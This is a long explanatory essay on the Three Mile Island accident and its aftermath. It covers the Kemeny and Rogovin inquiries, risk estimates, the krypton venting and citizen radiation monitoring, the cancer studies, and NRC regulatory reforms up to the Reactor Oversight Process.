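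Another NRC official and an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, had also pointed out how a crew might go wrong in this kind of accident. In all, four people in three organizations had raised the problem, although warnings always look clearer afterwards and the NRC received a great many reports that led to nothing. The Kemeny Commission called the underlying fault a lack of "closure": people raised safety issues and sometimes studied them, but did not carry them through to a decision.

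Most of this looks more like disorganization than regulatory capture. The evidence closest to Carpenter and Moss's standard concerns instruments for diagnosing accidents. The NRC considered requiring more of them as early as 1975, but the commission found that opposition from the Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade group, delayed the requirement. Pigford replied that the proposal seemed to lack a technical basis and that the instruments at Three Mile Island had enough range, although the control room displayed only part of it. The commission wrote cautiously that the NRC had "sometimes erred on the side of the industry's convenience."

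### A single administrator and an outside watchdog

The commission unanimously recommended abolishing the five-member body that ran the NRC. The president would replace it with a single administrator from outside the agency, appointed with the Senate's consent, and could remove that administrator. A separate oversight committee of up to 15 people, including at least one state governor and members of the general public, would report on the agency and the industry at least once a year.

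To explain why, McPherson read out the NRC commissioners' sworn testimony about their jobs. The chairman, Joseph Hendrie, described himself as "nominally" the chief executive. McPherson concluded that the NRC was more unmanaged than mismanaged.

Several members of Congress were unconvinced. Hart did not want to lose the variety of views on a five-member body, and Senator Jennings Randolph worried that the White House could pressure a single administrator. Kemeny answered at the U.S. Congress hearing that the Senate would have to approve the appointment, and that voters should decide nuclear policy by electing a president. His second point is weaker than his first, because a president who can dismiss the regulator can also press it to approve a plant, and people who know this have a reason to doubt its approvals.

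The oversight committee was meant to ease some of this worry. Kemeny said the members would not have recommended the administrator without it, and Taylor said he would have serious doubts about giving one person so much authority without outside oversight. Carter's own reorganization plan kept the five commissioners and gave the chairman more power. GAO's *The Most Studied Nuclear Accident in History* endorsed the plan.

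Other recommendations dealt with faults that the commission had found:

- The NRC should set deadlines for resolving generic problems.
- Unless the cost of a safety improvement clearly outweighed its value, the NRC should presume in favor of making it.
- Control-room staff should graduate from accredited training institutions and pass every part of the licensing examination.
- New plants should be as far from population centers as feasible, and no new plant should operate without an approved state emergency plan.
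- The industry should set and police its own standards of excellence, because meeting the government's rules did not guarantee safety.

### How the commission explained 0.7 deaths

The Kemeny Commission projected 0.7 additional cancer deaths and explained that this figure is an average, like the 2.3 children in the average American family. It then used the Poisson distribution, which gives the probability of any number of rare, independent events when the average is known. If the average is *m*, the probability of exactly *k* events is *e*^(−*m*) × *m*^*k* / *k*!. For no deaths at an average of 0.7, this is *e*^(−0.7), or about 50 percent.

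The first column of figures below extends the commission's calculation. The second repeats it for an average twice as high.

| Additional cancer deaths | Chance if the average is 0.7 | Chance if the average is 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 25% |
| 1 | 35% | 35% |
| 2 | 12% | 24% |
| 3 | 3% | 11% |
| 4 | 0.5% | 4% |
| 5 or more | 0.1% | 1.4% |

The commission compared this with the 325,000 cancer deaths expected anyway among the 2 million people within 50 miles, or roughly a one-in-six chance for each person. The accident raised each person's risk by about one in three million on average. The commission said the 325,000 figure could be off by 1,000 either way, so no study could ever detect fewer than 10 extra deaths. Random variation alone would make so few deaths undetectable, since under the same Poisson formula a total of 325,000 typically varies by about 570, its square root.

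This is an unusually good explanation of risk for a government document. It explains what the number means, acknowledges that somebody may die, and explains why nobody will ever be able to identify the victim. The Rasmussen report's meteorite comparison was much less candid.

The Poisson formula accounts only for chance, and the average was also uncertain. Scientists disagreed about how to estimate harm at low doses, as the commission noted, and radiation monitoring was poor in the first hours. At the congressional hearing, Representative James Weaver of Oregon said he could not imagine how the staff knew how much radioactivity had escaped. Paul Marks, the physician on the commission, replied that monitoring had been fairly adequate from about midday on the first day. The staff's experts thought their estimates were off by no more than a factor of two.

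If doubling the dose doubles the expected number of deaths, the right-hand column applies. The chance of no deaths falls to 25 percent, but the chance of 10 or more is still only about two in a million. So the conclusion is still reassuring even with an error as large as Marks allowed. It would not satisfy someone who thought the instruments had missed a release many times larger, and Weaver did not seem satisfied.

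### The Rogovin inquiry

The NRC paid for its own inquiry, led by the lawyer Mitchell Rogovin. *NRC Special Inquiry on TMI (Rogovin Report)* (Rogovin, 1980) set out to explain both the technical side of the accident and how the NRC's regulatory processes had worked. The NRC recognized that investigating itself raised a conflict of interest. According to Devanney's *TMI Lessons*, a later critique of both inquiries, the ground rules were designed to give an outsider's view.

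The GAO auditors judged that the investigations of the accident differed in depth but were generally consistent. The Kemeny Commission had written that agreement between separate groups should add weight to their conclusions. Such agreement adds less weight if the groups could have made the same mistake.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an inquiry condemns a bad regulator 90 percent of the time and a sound one 30 percent of the time, perhaps because people want someone to blame after an accident. One condemnation then triples the odds that the regulator is bad. A second, independent condemnation triples them again, to nine times the original odds. If the second inquiry merely adopted the first one's conclusion, the odds remain at three times the original.

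The Rogovin and Kemeny inquiries studied the same accident and drew on much of the same evidence, and Rogovin's team finished later, so the two were not fully independent. On the other hand, an inquiry that the NRC paid for had more reason to go easy on it, which makes its criticism more convincing. The better confirmation came from before the accident. The GAO auditors noted that their office's earlier reports had identified many of the same problems, when nobody was looking for someone to blame for Three Mile Island. (GAO did have some interest in pointing out that it had been right.)

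All this supports the criticism of how the NRC worked, but it is much weaker evidence that reactors were unacceptably dangerous. Devanney argues that both inquiries assumed from the start that an accident like this one was intolerable, even though it did no detectable radiation harm to the public. If so, their agreement is not evidence that such an accident is intolerable.

### The failed votes on a moratorium

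The members considered several proposals to stop issuing construction permits for a time. Any recommendation needed seven of the twelve votes. A proposal to stop new permits until the president and Congress could consider the inquiries' recommendations got six votes, with four against and two abstentions. Another, to stop permits until the NRC adopted rules for building plants far from towns, also got six, with three against and three abstentions.

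Kemeny pointed out that eight members had voted for at least one version of the idea. Pigford wrote that the commission had rejected it by eight votes to four, apparently counting the vote on a stronger version.

According to Kemeny, the members could not agree on what should end a moratorium. He did not vote for the version tied to new siting rules because the existing NRC could have written the rules and ended the moratorium itself. McPherson questioned how long an adequate opportunity for Congress to consider the recommendations would be: "Does it mean 3 years or next month?" The members instead unanimously recommended that before issuing any new license, the NRC should consider the need for new safety improvements, check the company's competence and require an approved emergency plan. Taylor thought this amounted to a moratorium, but McPherson said that some of the absent members had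 not thought they were voting for one.

At a congressional hearing, Representative Edward Markey of Massachusetts, who was sponsoring a six-month moratorium, told the commission's members that they lacked "the courage" of their convictions. They had found the NRC unable to provide an acceptable level of safety but would let it keep licensing plants. He compared this to repairing a defective car while it was moving.

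Marks gave the best reply, which was that stopping construction permits would do nothing about the 72 reactors already running with the existing crews and procedures, because it would affect only plants that were ten years or more from operating. He would have voted for Markey's bill but did not think it very substantive.

Markey could have answered with the commission's own finding that the NRC could be reluctant to order major changes when a plant applied for its operating license, because the company had by then spent or committed hundreds of millions of dollars. That is a reason to stop before construction begins. Pigford disputed the finding, saying that companies already described the major safety features well enough when they applied to build.

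### Whether the commission overstated the danger

Pigford's criticism was the opposite of Markey's. He said that the containment had worked, that radiation doses were small, and that the staff's calculations suggested the containment would probably have held even after a full core melt. He thought the investigation gave no basis for concluding that reactors were unsafe, and that several commission members had gone well beyond the facts. He also said that the commission had not taken evidence on most of the industry, and that the industry was already making many of the changes the commission wanted.

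The Kemeny Commission had anticipated part of this. It listed what the containment calculation left out, including crew mistakes after the fuel melted and weak points where pipes and doors passed through the walls. The result also depended on the hard rock under this plant. The commission's main reply was that people running a reactor should never have to experiment, and on the first day those in charge had gone beyond anything they understood. The accident would also cost at least $1 billion.

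The discovery in the 1980s that about half the core had melted showed that the commission had been right to stress how little anyone knew, and that Pigford had been right to say the containment could withstand extensive melting. Regardless of how close the accident came to disaster, the NRC had ignored its inspector.

### Whether the report changed public confidence

The commission wrote that the accident had lowered public confidence in the NRC and the nuclear industry, and warned that without fundamental changes the NRC and the industry would eventually destroy that confidence. It did not show how its own work affected public opinion. The spring 1979 polls by CBS News, the *New York Times* and Gallup can't show this either, because they were taken about six months before the report. A proper test would require asking people the same question about the NRC shortly before and after the report's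 release on October 30, 1979. Even then, the congressional investigations and the news from the damaged plant would make the results hard to interpret.

In the surveys of nearby residents, most respondents thought the government and the utilities were still losing the public's trust. This is weak evidence that the report did not restore trust locally. The commission did not aim to restore trust in an unreformed NRC, and a reader who accepted its findings should have trusted the NRC less.

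The U.S. Congress hearing contains some evidence about people who followed the inquiry closely. Representative Morris Udall had begun to accept assurances about reactor safety before the accident, but now leaned towards a conditional moratorium, citing the revelations of the commission "and those of others". Representative Richard Cheney said that within 24 hours both supporters and opponents of nuclear power had used the report to defend what they already believed. Both sides could do this easily, as Kemeny's answers show. He told Randolph that the plants were safe but the people who ran them were not, and moments later agreed that the risks of nuclear power were not within tolerable limits.

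Some commission members had changed their minds too. Carolyn Lewis, the journalism professor, said she had arrived knowing nothing about nuclear power and now wished the country had never adopted it. Taylor had been fairly comfortable with reactor safety before the accident, because he assumed small failures would give warning and people would fix the cause before anything terrible happened. After six months of evidence he was much less confident, because neither the NRC nor the industry had responded to some very strong signals.

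## How people near Three Mile Island judged the cleanup and its radiation data

In April 1979, 69 percent of people living around Three Mile Island approved of how the government was managing the accident. The following March only 32 percent did, according to Walker. He attributes the drop partly to criticism in the Kemeny and Rogovin reports and to transcripts of the NRC commissioners' meetings during the crisis, which had become public. Approval had fallen just as the NRC was about to ask residents to accept a deliberate release of radioactive gas.

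### The plan to vent the krypton

The damaged reactor's containment building contained krypton-85, a radioactive gas that forms when uranium splits. Workers could not stay inside for long until it was removed. Metropolitan Edison wanted to vent it into the atmosphere, and the NRC's staff thought this was the best option. Krypton-85 hardly reacts with anything, including the body. More than 99 percent of its emissions are beta particles, which travel less than six feet in air and about a tenth of an inch in flesh, so a passing cloud irradiates mostly the skin and, if inhaled, the lungs.

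On March 19, 1980, about 500 people packed a fire hall in Middletown to hear NRC staff explain the plan. People who couldn't fit inside banged on the windows, and some in the hall shouted "liar" and "murderer." One resident told the officials, "I want to believe you, but I don't."

The biologist Bruce Molholt argued against venting in *Comment to NUREG-0662* (Molholt, 1980), written for the TMI Legal Fund, which represented opponents. He said that there was no emergency and that workers could already enter the building in protective clothing with their own air supply. By his figures, krypton contributed 0.8 rem an hour to the total gamma radiation inside of 2.0 rem an hour (a rem is 1,000 millirem), so removing it would let a worker stay for 2.5 hours instead of 1.5. He said the company could install equipment to capture the gas in the meantime. He also argued that every dose carries some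 risk, that nobody could control the weather, and that the NRC had relied largely on information from the company, which wanted the cheapest method.

The NRC could not answer that last complaint by repeating its own conclusions. Governor Thornburgh instead asked for an assessment from the Union of Concerned Scientists, which had fought the Atomic Energy Commission over emergency cooling. Its experts reported that none of four possible methods, including venting, would seriously endanger the public, although venting would add to people's stress. They had every reason to announce any danger they found, so they were more credible than the NRC on this point. Walker thinks Thornburgh's approach eased local fears somewhat.

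The release began on June 28 and put about 44,000 curies into the air over about two weeks (a curie is 37 billion atomic decays per second). Millions of curies of gas had escaped during the accident. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) measured krypton at five fixed stations and sent two mobile units into the plume. The highest doses in EPA's *Environmental radioactivity at the TMI (Three Mile Island), venting phase* were 0.86 millirem to the skin and 0.0071 millirem to the whole body. The average American gets that whole-body dose from natural sources in about 12 minutes. Even if Molholt was right that no dose is perfectly safe, a risk proportional to this dose would have been tiny.

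### Residents with Geiger counters

People near the plant had been asking for their own monitors since the summer of 1979. Lancaster County looked into buying a system but gave up when the price passed $100,000. The mayor of Middletown wrote to President Carter asking for monitoring by an agency not already involved at Three Mile Island. The US Department of Energy eventually sponsored a monitoring program with Pennsylvania State University and the state's Department of Environmental Resources, and the EPA lent equipment. The NRC and Metropolitan Edison joined the early planning meetings but were not sponsors.

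*The Citizen Radiation Monitoring Program for the TMI Area* (Baratta, Gricar and Jester, 1981) describes a program covering twelve municipalities around the plant. Local officials nominated 51 people, including a postal carrier, secretaries, police officers, engineers and retirees. About half had taken a course in chemistry or physics, and eleven had some training in radiation monitoring. They were not a random sample, and an official choosing four people for a technical job would probably pass over residents who had been openly angry at the NRC.

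The nominees took a 36-hour course over three weeks at a Penn State campus a few miles from the plant. In one session they went to the university's research reactor and measured radiation as its power rose. The course covered more than how to read a chart because the organizers wanted the monitors to be able to explain the readings to their neighbors. Of the 40 people who took the final exam, 36 passed.

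The instructors took no position on nuclear power and left the controversial topics until they had earned some credibility. Even so, the volunteers in the class found it hard to accept a lecture on health effects that compared the risks of radiation with those of chemical and biological hazards. They otherwise thought well of their teachers, but after the comparison they began to question other things the instructor had told them. The executive summary of the Rasmussen report had relied on the same sort of comparison.

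The organizers disagreed about which instruments to use, so Penn State staff built a plastic-walled room of 200 cubic feet, filled it with krypton at 22 times the concentration allowed in public areas, and tested eleven detector systems. The ion chambers, which respond to gamma rays, could not detect the gas. Geiger probes with thin windows, which let beta particles in, rose from under 100 counts a minute to around 2,000. If residents had received only ion chambers, they would have detected nothing during the venting whether or not krypton was present, so the readings would have been no basis for reassurance.

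Each town got a Geiger counter and an ion chamber. If only the Geiger counter reading rose, the cause was probably krypton, but if both readings rose, something else might be escaping.

The instruments recorded on paper strips. At about six every evening, a monitor tore off the day's strip, wrote the high, low and average readings on a form, signed it and posted a copy at the site, where anyone could look at the instruments at any hour. A courier took the strips to Harrisburg the next morning. State staff checked them, corrected mistakes and sent a summary to the towns, the press and the NRC. Publication started on May 23, so residents had seen five weeks of normal readings before the venting began. Some news outlets never carried the results because they already got figures from the government and the company.

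Over 42 days, the twelve stations together lost 53 days of readings to faulty equipment and 29 because nobody took them, about one-sixth of the total. The chart recorders jammed constantly. The people taking the readings made 32 errors, mostly minor misreadings. They detected krypton at ten of the twelve stations. The highest total skin dose, 0.105 millirem at a station a mile from the plant, was about an eighth of the highest dose the EPA reported. The two figures are compatible because a fixed station measures only what blows over it, while the EPA's mobile units searched for the plume.

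Baratta and colleagues, who had helped design the radiation monitoring program, concluded that it had given the public a credible source of information. Their evidence about the public came from interviews with officials and monitors. The mayor of Middletown, for example, thought the program had done a great deal to ease tension during the venting. But they surveyed only the monitors, on the first and last days of the course, and not the neighbors who were expected to trust the readings.

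The monitors rated the information from eleven organizations on a scale from 1 ("I trust it completely") to 5 ("I never trust it"). These are the averages for eight of the organizations.

| Source of information | First day | Last day |
|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania State University | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Township officials | 2.3 | 2.4 |
| State Department of Environmental Resources | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| EPA | 2.7 | 2.2 |
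| US Department of Energy | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| Governor's office | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| NRC | 3.3 | 3.5 |
| Metropolitan Edison | 3.9 | 3.6 |

Only the EPA's improvement was statistically significant, and with eleven organizations rated, one such result could be due to chance. After the course, the monitors were more confident that they had enough information to judge their own safety, and less inclined to think local radiation was above safe levels. The course therefore seems to have reassured them about radiation without increasing their trust in the NRC.

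The monitors did not distrust everyone in government. Their program used federal money and borrowed federal instruments, and state employees checked every reading, so it was less independent than its name suggests. The monitors still accepted it, and they even rated the Department of Energy, a promoter of nuclear power, above the NRC. The group was small, but the NRC's conduct during the accident probably mattered more to them than its formal independence.

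### Whole-body counts and the advisory panel

In April 1979, officials offered people living near the plant whole-body counts, in which detectors pick up gamma rays from radioactive material inside a person. The counts found no radioactive material from the accident. A count can show whether a particular person is contaminated, which a monitoring station a mile away cannot do. But a technician runs the machine, and the person being measured has to trust the result. Counts also miss a good deal of exposure, because xenon, the main gas released in the accident, leaves the body quickly, and radiation from a cloud outside the body leaves nothing behind to count. A clean result in mid-April was therefore good evidence that a person had no lasting contamination, but weak evidence about the dose they had received on March 30.

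The Advisory Panel for the Decontamination of Unit 2, which sat from 1980 to 1993, let residents ask questions at its meetings. Its members were private citizens, scientists and elected officials, and it had met perhaps 60 times by 1988. The Los Angeles Times' *Three Mile Island, 9 Years Later* quotes a participant who remembered "the full media blitz" at early meetings. By 1988 most people, except those with property near the plant, had lost interest. They may have been satisfied or just tired. The panel lasted far longer than the venting did, which gave residents a chance to see whether officials kept their promises, but it had no readings of its own to compare with the officials' readings.

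TMI-2 Solutions later took over the damaged reactor to dismantle it, and it set up a new community panel. Its parent company's spokesman told WHYY that the panel's sole purpose was to keep the community informed. Residents had reason to want a panel that also advised on the cleanup, because in 2018 the fund for dismantling the reactor held only about $899 million of the estimated $1.35 billion cost.

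### The melted core

A few days after the accident, the NRC estimated that 2 to 15 percent of the core was damaged and that any melting of the fuel was insignificant. Nobody could look inside the reactor vessel until July 1982, when engineers lowered a camera into it. They found a large empty space and a heap of rubble where the top of the core had been. The company said it was "encouraged" because it saw broken fuel pellets rather than melted ones. In February 1985 inspectors found strong evidence that some fuel had melted. The estimate of how much of the core had melted was 35 to 45 percent in 1987 and about half in 1988.

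Engineers had good excuses for each of these mistakes, but every revision raised the estimate. New evidence should lower unbiased estimates about as often as it raises them. A resident who noticed the pattern could reasonably assume that the next official figure would also be too low.

The core had held about 64 million curies of iodine-131, which is much more dangerous than krypton because the thyroid gland absorbs it. Less than 20 curies of the iodine reached the atmosphere, even though half the core had melted. Critics had been wrong to say that a meltdown would inevitably break the containment.

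Walker believes that if officials had known the state of the core in 1979, the NRC would have recommended a full evacuation and Thornburgh would have ordered one. Many of the 144,000 people who left did so without being officially advised to. They were right to suspect that the reactor was in worse shape than they were being told, though leaving spared them only a small dose of radiation. It is hard to tell how much the news about the core changed local opinion, because it came out over six years in which residents were also fighting over the plant's other reactor.

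### Restarting the undamaged reactor

The first reactor at Three Mile Island was shut down for refueling when the second one melted down. The NRC ordered it to stay shut, though its owners wanted to restart it within weeks. In May 1982, voters in three nearby counties opposed the restart by large margins in a nonbinding referendum. The vote measured opposition to the plant more than beliefs about radiation levels, but many more people voted than took part in any of the surveys.

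A local group, People Against Nuclear Energy, sued to make the NRC consider the psychological effect of a restart on residents. It won in the federal appeals court in January 1982 but lost in the Supreme Court in April 1983. If the appeals court's ruling had stood, the NRC would have had to assess distrust before a reactor could run.

Meanwhile, the company kept giving people reasons to doubt it. In 1981 the NRC reported that two shift supervisors had cheated on their operator examinations, and the company's own investigators later found cheating going back to August 1979. In 1983 a grand jury indicted Metropolitan Edison for falsifying leak test results for the second reactor before the accident. It pleaded guilty to one count and no contest to six more. Residents who had been told that their distrust was emotional now had documentary evidence that the company had been dishonest about safety.

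The NRC's staff reported in 1984 that the owners had replaced the executives mainly responsible. On May 29, 1985, the commissioners voted four to one to approve the restart, although Thornburgh had asked for further delay. The dissenter, James Asselstine, doubted that the company had the integrity to run the plant safely. The reactor started up that October, and only about 50 people protested. By then the courts had ruled and Thornburgh was urging people to accept the decision, so the small turnout is poor evidence that people had changed their minds.

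Raymond Goldsteen and John Schorr studied the towns of Goldsboro and Newberry using interviews from 1979 to 1986. According to the synopsis at Blackwell's, they argue in their book that mistrust and anger after the accident changed how residents saw government, technology and private enterprise. This fits the loss of trust that *Risk cognition and the public* reported across a much wider area.

Some residents went back to measuring radiation themselves. *Monitoring local radiation monitoring in the US* (1990), from the anti-nuclear newsletter Nuclear Monitor, describes fifteen homeowners downwind of the plant who had set up their own network. Its account of a similar network at the Pilgrim plant in Massachusetts inadvertently shows the difficulty such groups faced. Thirty volunteers there had $275 monitors that sounded an alarm above 30 counts a minute, three times the normal background.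 They reported three excessive releases, and each time the authorities told them it was a normal fluctuation.

Chance could explain some of this. If the background averages 10 counts a minute, the probability of exceeding 30 in any single minute is about one in 12 million, by the Poisson formula. Thirty monitors running all year record nearly 16 million minutes, so together they should produce about one false alarm a year. Chance is much less likely to explain several monitors going off together. To deal with false alarms, the 1980 program had a second instrument at each station and a telephone number for reporting odd readings, while a private network had to rely on the authorities it had been set up to check.

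### The cancer studies

State health officials reported in 1985 that cancer deaths within 20 miles of the plant had been no higher than normal after the accident. Other researchers also investigated, because most cancers take longer to develop than the time that had passed and residents had alleged a sharp increase. Walker describes the three main efforts.

| Lead author | People and period | Evidence | Conclusion |
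|---|---|---|---|
| Maureen Hatch, Columbia (1990) | Residents within 10 miles, 1975–85 | Cancer cases in the records of 19 hospitals, compared with estimated exposure | No convincing sign that radiation raised cancer risk |
| Steve Wing, North Carolina (1997) | The same | A new analysis of Hatch's data | Radiation raised rates of leukemia and lung cancer |
| Evelyn Talbott, Pittsburgh (2000, with a later update) | 32,135 people within 5 miles, 1979–92, then to 1998 | Deaths among people whose medical histories and movements the state had recorded in 1979 | No consistent sign of an effect |

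Hatch's team found a small rise in cancers in 1982, but it did not match the pattern of radiation exposure, and they suggested stress as a possible cause. Wing's team thought Hatch's team had been biased against finding a link between radiation and cancer, and argued that more radiation must have escaped than officials had reported. Hatch and her colleagues called Wing's article "tendentious and unbalanced."

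Both teams were working from the same cancer cases, so much of their disagreement was about how far to trust the official doses. *Cancer Risks near Nuclear Facilities*, a later article that Wing co-wrote, shows how hard it would be to detect the effect of doses that low. The official average dose within five miles was 10 to 25 millirem, which would raise the cancer rate by less than 0.05% on the standard risk estimates of the time. In a population with 5,000 cancers, that means at most two or three extra cases, while chance alone typically moves the total by about 70 either way. The effect would have to be more than 50 times larger to be distinguishable from chance.

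If the official doses were right, the harm was undetectable, as the Kemeny Commission had said, and any increase a study found must have had some other cause. Wing was right that researchers who assume the doses are correct cannot test them. But his own result has an obvious weakness, because lung cancer depends heavily on smoking, and hospital records for a whole area don't reliably show who smoked where.

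Talbott's study is stronger in one respect, because her team followed named individuals and knew where they had been during the ten days after the accident. But it counted only deaths, so it missed cancers that people survived. Talbott reported slightly more cancer deaths among those who might have had higher doses, but pointed out that anyone who runs 20 or more analyses should expect a couple of positive results by chance. With 20 independent tests at the usual 5 percent threshold, the chance of at least one false positive is about 64 percent.

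Researchers still disagree about how much radiation people near Three Mile Island received. *A comparative assessment of major international disasters* gives an average dose of 1.5 millirem within 80 kilometers and a maximum of 85, and calls a link with thyroid cancer uncertain. *Radiobiological shot noise explains Three Mile Island biodosimetry* defends estimates of nearly 100,000 millirem for some people, and cites hundreds of residents who remembered reddened skin, hair loss or vomiting. By a common risk estimate, a dose that size adds about 5 percentage points to a person's chance of dying of cancer. Talbott could hardly have missed the 1,600 or so extra cancer deaths that would eventually result if everyone in her study had received that dose, but she could easily have missed a few dozen people with very high doses.

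### Who controlled the research money

The Three Mile Island Public Health Fund, which a federal court order had created in 1981, paid for Hatch's study, so neither the NRC nor the company controlled it. The fund also seems to have been willing to pay for research with awkward findings. In 1984 it had sponsored a study of weaknesses in the official radiation data, led by Jan Beyea, a National Audubon Society scientist and prominent critic of nuclear power, who then joined Hatch's team.

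Nobody appears to have asked residents whether any of this made them more likely to believe the results. It did not satisfy Wing and his colleagues, who complained that the fund had imposed limits on Hatch's research. Even when a court decides who pays for research, someone still has to decide what the researchers may assume. Beyea's involvement was probably better evidence of fairness than the court's, for the same reason that it had been worth asking the Union of Concerned Scientists about the krypton.

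Courts could not replace the measurements that nobody took during the accident. Baratta and colleagues estimated that it released 2.5 million curies of gas, Walker up to 13 million, and Molholt 20 million or more. When the plant vented krypton in 1980, residents had instruments running in twelve towns and five weeks of earlier readings for comparison.

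## The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's reforms, 1979 to 2002

After the Three Mile Island accident, the NRC changed its rules for every commercial reactor in the country. It stopped issuing operating licenses until February 1980, according to *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* (Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, 2026), a history of attempts to reform the agency. Its budget grew from $325.8 million to $423 million, according to Bowdoin College's *President Carter's Measured Response*.

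The NRC collected its short-term and long-term plans in the TMI Action Plan, according to The Nation's *After Three Mile Island*. The most direct fixes concerned the control room. A task force under Roger Mattson wanted instruments that showed directly how much water covered the core and whether the relief valve was open. The NRC also made the licensing of senior operators stricter and required more practice on simulators. These measures addressed the specific mistakes of March 28, but people living near a plant had no way to see the changes.

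The NRC had begun stationing inspectors permanently at some plants in 1977, and after the Three Mile Island accident it put at least two at every site. The inspector at Three Mile Island had read company documents, and an inspector who walks through the plant every day is harder to mislead. But one who works beside the same people for years risks cultural capture, which means coming to see things as they do. Outsiders could read the inspection reports but could not tell what the inspectors had missed.

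A new Office for Analysis and Evaluation of Operational Data looked for patterns in incident reports from all plants. It was supposed to catch warnings like the 1977 incident at Davis-Besse. The public would be unlikely to notice when the office's warnings prevented an accident.

Residents could see much more of the emergency planning. An August 1980 rule barred new plants from getting an operating license without a satisfactory emergency plan and required existing plants to develop adequate procedures. Planners had to prepare for direct exposure to radiation within about 10 miles of a plant and for contaminated food within about 50. Plants eventually began testing their plans every two years in exercises with state and local agencies.

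The emergency planning rule also gave local governments some power over licensing, since a plant might not open if they refused to take part in planning. Walker reports that in July 1979 the Senate three times narrowly rejected proposals to let the NRC write plans for states that would not cooperate. On Long Island, Suffolk County later refused to take part in planning for the Shoreham plant, which never entered commercial operation. Residents did not have to trust the NRC's judgment about evacuation, because their county could act on its own.

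The chairman gained executive power, especially in emergencies, and is now both the NRC's official spokesman and its principal executive (Geiger, 2026, *The transformation of the NRC*). President Carter's advisers had opposed a single administrator because they thought one would politicize the agency's decisions. Carter also replaced Joseph Hendrie as chairman in December 1979. The change could be read as a sign of reform, but President Reagan made Hendrie chairman again 15 months later.

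Plants ran better after Three Mile Island. They produced power 50 to 60 percent of the time in the 1970s and 70 percent of the time a decade later. Automatic shutdowns, safety-system failures and workers' radiation doses all fell after the mid-1980s. The NRC and the industry changed so many things within a few years that it is impossible to tell from these figures which reforms mattered most.

### The industry's own inspectors

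Utility executives realized after Three Mile Island that one badly run plant could ruin all of them. In 1979 they set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which opened in January 1980 with a budget of $11 million and plans to hire 200 professionals. INPO inspects plants, rates them against its own standards and puts pressure on the executives of the weak ones. Walker quotes a scholar who called this "management by embarrassment." INPO kept its ratings from the public, so the executives were embarrassed in front of their peers. Its founders also hoped that good self-policing would keep the NRC out of their management.

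In 1987 it emerged that operators and shift supervisors at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania routinely slept on duty. The NRC shut the reactor for two years, and INPO persuaded the owner's board to replace its top executives. INPO could evidently influence a company's management in ways that a government inspector would find difficult. But it had been rating plants for years and had not stopped the sleeping, and it pressed the board while the NRC was keeping the reactor shut.

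In 1984 the Critical Mass Energy Project, a group founded by Ralph Nader, asked the NRC for a set of INPO's safety reports on plant construction and operation, which were separate from the ratings. INPO had shared such reports with the NRC since 1982 under an agreement, as Judge Harry Edwards noted in a later ruling. The NRC refused the request, citing an exemption in the Freedom of Information Act for confidential business information.

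The case lasted eight years. Under the existing test, the NRC could withhold the reports if releasing them would make such information harder to obtain or would harm INPO's competitive position. A district judge sided with the NRC in 1986, but Ginsburg (1987), in *Critical Mass Energy Project, Appellant v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, wrote for an appeals panel that the NRC had not yet shown that the exemption applied. The district judge sided with the NRC again in 1990. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Significant New Decisions* (1991), the judge accepted that disclosure would make the NRC less effective by creating "antagonism." The appeals panel reversed again in 1991.

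On August 21, 1992, the full appeals court ruled for the NRC by seven votes to four. Under the new test, as the U.S. Department of Justice's *New Leading Case Under Exemption 4* (1992) explains, the government may keep information secret if a company provides it voluntarily and would not customarily release it to the public. The NRC no longer had to show that disclosing such information would cause harm.

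### Whether secrecy buys candor

Environmental Law Reporter's *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992) describes how INPO compiled its reports from candid comments by plant employees. If an operator admits to a visiting engineer that the night shift skips a step in a test, other plants can check whether their crews do the same. But the operator might say nothing if the remark could appear in a newspaper or a lawsuit, and INPO might write vaguer reports if it expected the public to read them. The NRC would then learn less from the reports than before.

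However, the NRC could legally require this information, so it did not depend entirely on INPO's goodwill. Secrecy also kept outsiders from learning whether the NRC acted on what it read. A reporter or a hostile engineer who had seen the early warnings from Davis-Besse might have drawn more attention to them than Babcock & Wilcox and the NRC did.

The courts never settled the factual question of how much disclosure would have reduced candor. Two appeals panels found the evidence of harm insufficient, and the full court then adopted a rule that made such evidence unnecessary. The 1992 decision therefore does not support the claim that employees speak more freely when reports are secret, though the claim is plausible. It is more plausible for employees' comments than for a plant's overall rating, which INPO could have published without revealing who said what. If ratings were published, however,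 plants would fight harder over them and raters might become more generous.

### Millstone and the old ratings

Under the NRC's own rating system, the Systematic Assessment of Licensee Performance, staff gave each plant numerical scores for operations, maintenance, engineering and plant support every 12 to 24 months. Separately, senior managers met twice a year to decide which plants belonged on a "watch list."

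Operators complained that much of this was subjective. In 1994 several utilities hired the consultants Towers Perrin to study the NRC, and 41 percent of the plant employees surveyed reported retribution for not going along with the NRC's requests. The utilities stood to benefit from that result. But in 1995 the NRC's inspector general found that inspectors lacked a clear idea of how to focus on the most important safety issues, which supports at least part of the complaint.

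The more damaging criticism was that the NRC was too lenient. In March 1996 *Time* magazine put George Galatis, an engineer at the Millstone plant in Connecticut, on its cover. He had objected that Millstone was moving used fuel into its storage pool in a way its operating license did not allow. The NRC had known about the practice for years but had put Millstone on its watch list only that January. A published rating was of little use to people in Connecticut if the NRC's staff could see a plant violating its license and leave it to an employee to object.

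The NRC responded by enforcing all its rules strictly. In 1997 its inspector general criticized this too, because it drew attention to matters with little bearing on safety. The same year the GAO faulted the NRC for tolerating declining performance at some plants and not making companies correct known deficiencies. Both criticisms could be true, since an agency can enforce minor rules strictly and still be slow to deal with a failing plant. Longstreth and colleagues write that to Congress the NRC looked "both captured and capricious."

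### How the Reactor Oversight Process grades a plant

The NRC replaced its ratings with the Reactor Oversight Process, which it tried at 13 reactors in 1999 and extended to all 103 in April 2000. The NRC's *Reactor Oversight* (2000) sets out the steps:

1. The NRC divides safety into seven areas, which it calls cornerstones. They include events that could start an accident, the systems that would limit one, the barriers that hold in radioactive material, and emergency preparedness.
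2. Every quarter the operator reports a set of performance indicators, such as the number of unplanned shutdowns. Each indicator gets a color according to fixed thresholds.
3. NRC inspectors check the operator's figures and inspect what the indicators do not cover.
4. Inspectors screen each problem they find for its effect on the risk of an accident. If the effect is very small, the finding is green. Otherwise risk specialists may analyze it further before the NRC settles on a color.
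5. The colors together put the reactor in a column of a table called the Action Matrix, which specifies how the NRC will respond.
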